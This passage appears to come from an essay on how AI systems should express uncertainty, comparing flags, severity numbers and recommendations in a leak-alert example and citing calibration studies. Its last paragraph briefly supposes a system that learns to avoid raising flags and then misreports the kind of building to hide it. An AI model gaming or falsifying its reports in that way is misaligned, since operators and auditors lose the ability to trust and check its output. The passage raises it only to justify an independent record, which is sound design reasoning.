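The table below compares possible reports in the leak example, assuming that the control room makes the best use of whatever it receives. The right thresholds are 40 for archives and 80 for car parks.

| What the system sends | Accuracy if the control room can't tell the building | Accuracy if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Flag with the best fixed cutoff | 80% | 90% |
| Flag at 40 in archives, 80 in car parks | 100% | 100% |
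| Severity as a number | 80% | 100% |
| Severity and kind of building | 100% | 100% |
| "Send someone" | 100% | 100% |

An exact severity number does no better than a flag with a fixed cutoff unless the control room also knows what kind of building the leak is in. If the control room knows only that the severity is 60, it still has to guess.

Naming the building has a similar limitation if the system still sends only a flag with a fixed cutoff, because accuracy then rises only to 90 per cent. Naming the building works best when the system also reports the number. With both, an auditor can also check each report, provided there is an independent record of the building. But the message is longer, and its reader may already be short of time. Longer messages can also mislead. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Mark Steyvers and co-authors in which longer explanations made people more confident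 in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right.

A model's numerical estimates of its own confidence can also be inaccurate, because they come from the same model as the words. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the stated percentages were off by 16.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 17.7 points for words carried over from another set of questions and much worse than the 8.2 points for words within the same set. GPT-4o was an exception, with errors of 7.6 points for numbers and 8.6 for words even within a set. Asking for percentages may therefore suit some models, but others give percentages that are precise without being very accurate.

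Fixed definitions make sense when the same probability calls for the same action everywhere. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches ranges of confidence to hedging phrases, based on a review of how people interpret those phrases. This should help readers who have never seen the definitions, though the climate panel's experience suggests also giving the range in the sentence. GPT-5.4's results show that at least one model can already keep to a short scale when given the probabilities. When the right action depends on the deployment, a fixed definition reduces accuracy. In the leak example, it lowers accuracy by 20 points but lets an auditor check the flag from the severity alone.

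Duan and colleagues leave the model's words unchanged and translate them into numbers with a table fitted to each model. This worked better than a table based on human usage. On a set of school mathematics problems, the values based on human usage did worse than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones (.41, where .5 is chance), and the fitted values raised this to about .6. Fitting the table requires answers that someone has already marked, and the shifts between tasks suggest that it would need refitting for new tasks. The method also suits software better than people, who are unlikely to look up what "very likely" means each time.

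Liu and Cohan told four models to pay attention to their own uncertainty. This instruction made the models' expressions differ less in the confidence behind them and, in most cases, made them slightly less reliable within a task.

Recommendations keep their meaning from one deployment to another, as "Please come" did on the nurse's form. In the table, "send someone" is the variable flag with a better label. With that label, a control room that can see the building has no reason to adjust for the building a second time.

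But to make a recommendation, the system has to know both the building and the right threshold for it. If only the control room knows the building, the control room is better off with the number. An insurer may care about the size of the leak and would learn very little about it from a recommendation. And as with the variable flag, the auditor can't judge a silence at 60 without finding out where the leak was.

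These remedies can be combined when the limit is readers' attention rather than the message format. The control room could see only "send someone", while the system stores the severity, the kind of building and the time of the check for anyone who needs them. The kind of building should come from the operator's records, because a system that had learned to avoid raising flags could also learn to report an archive as a car park.
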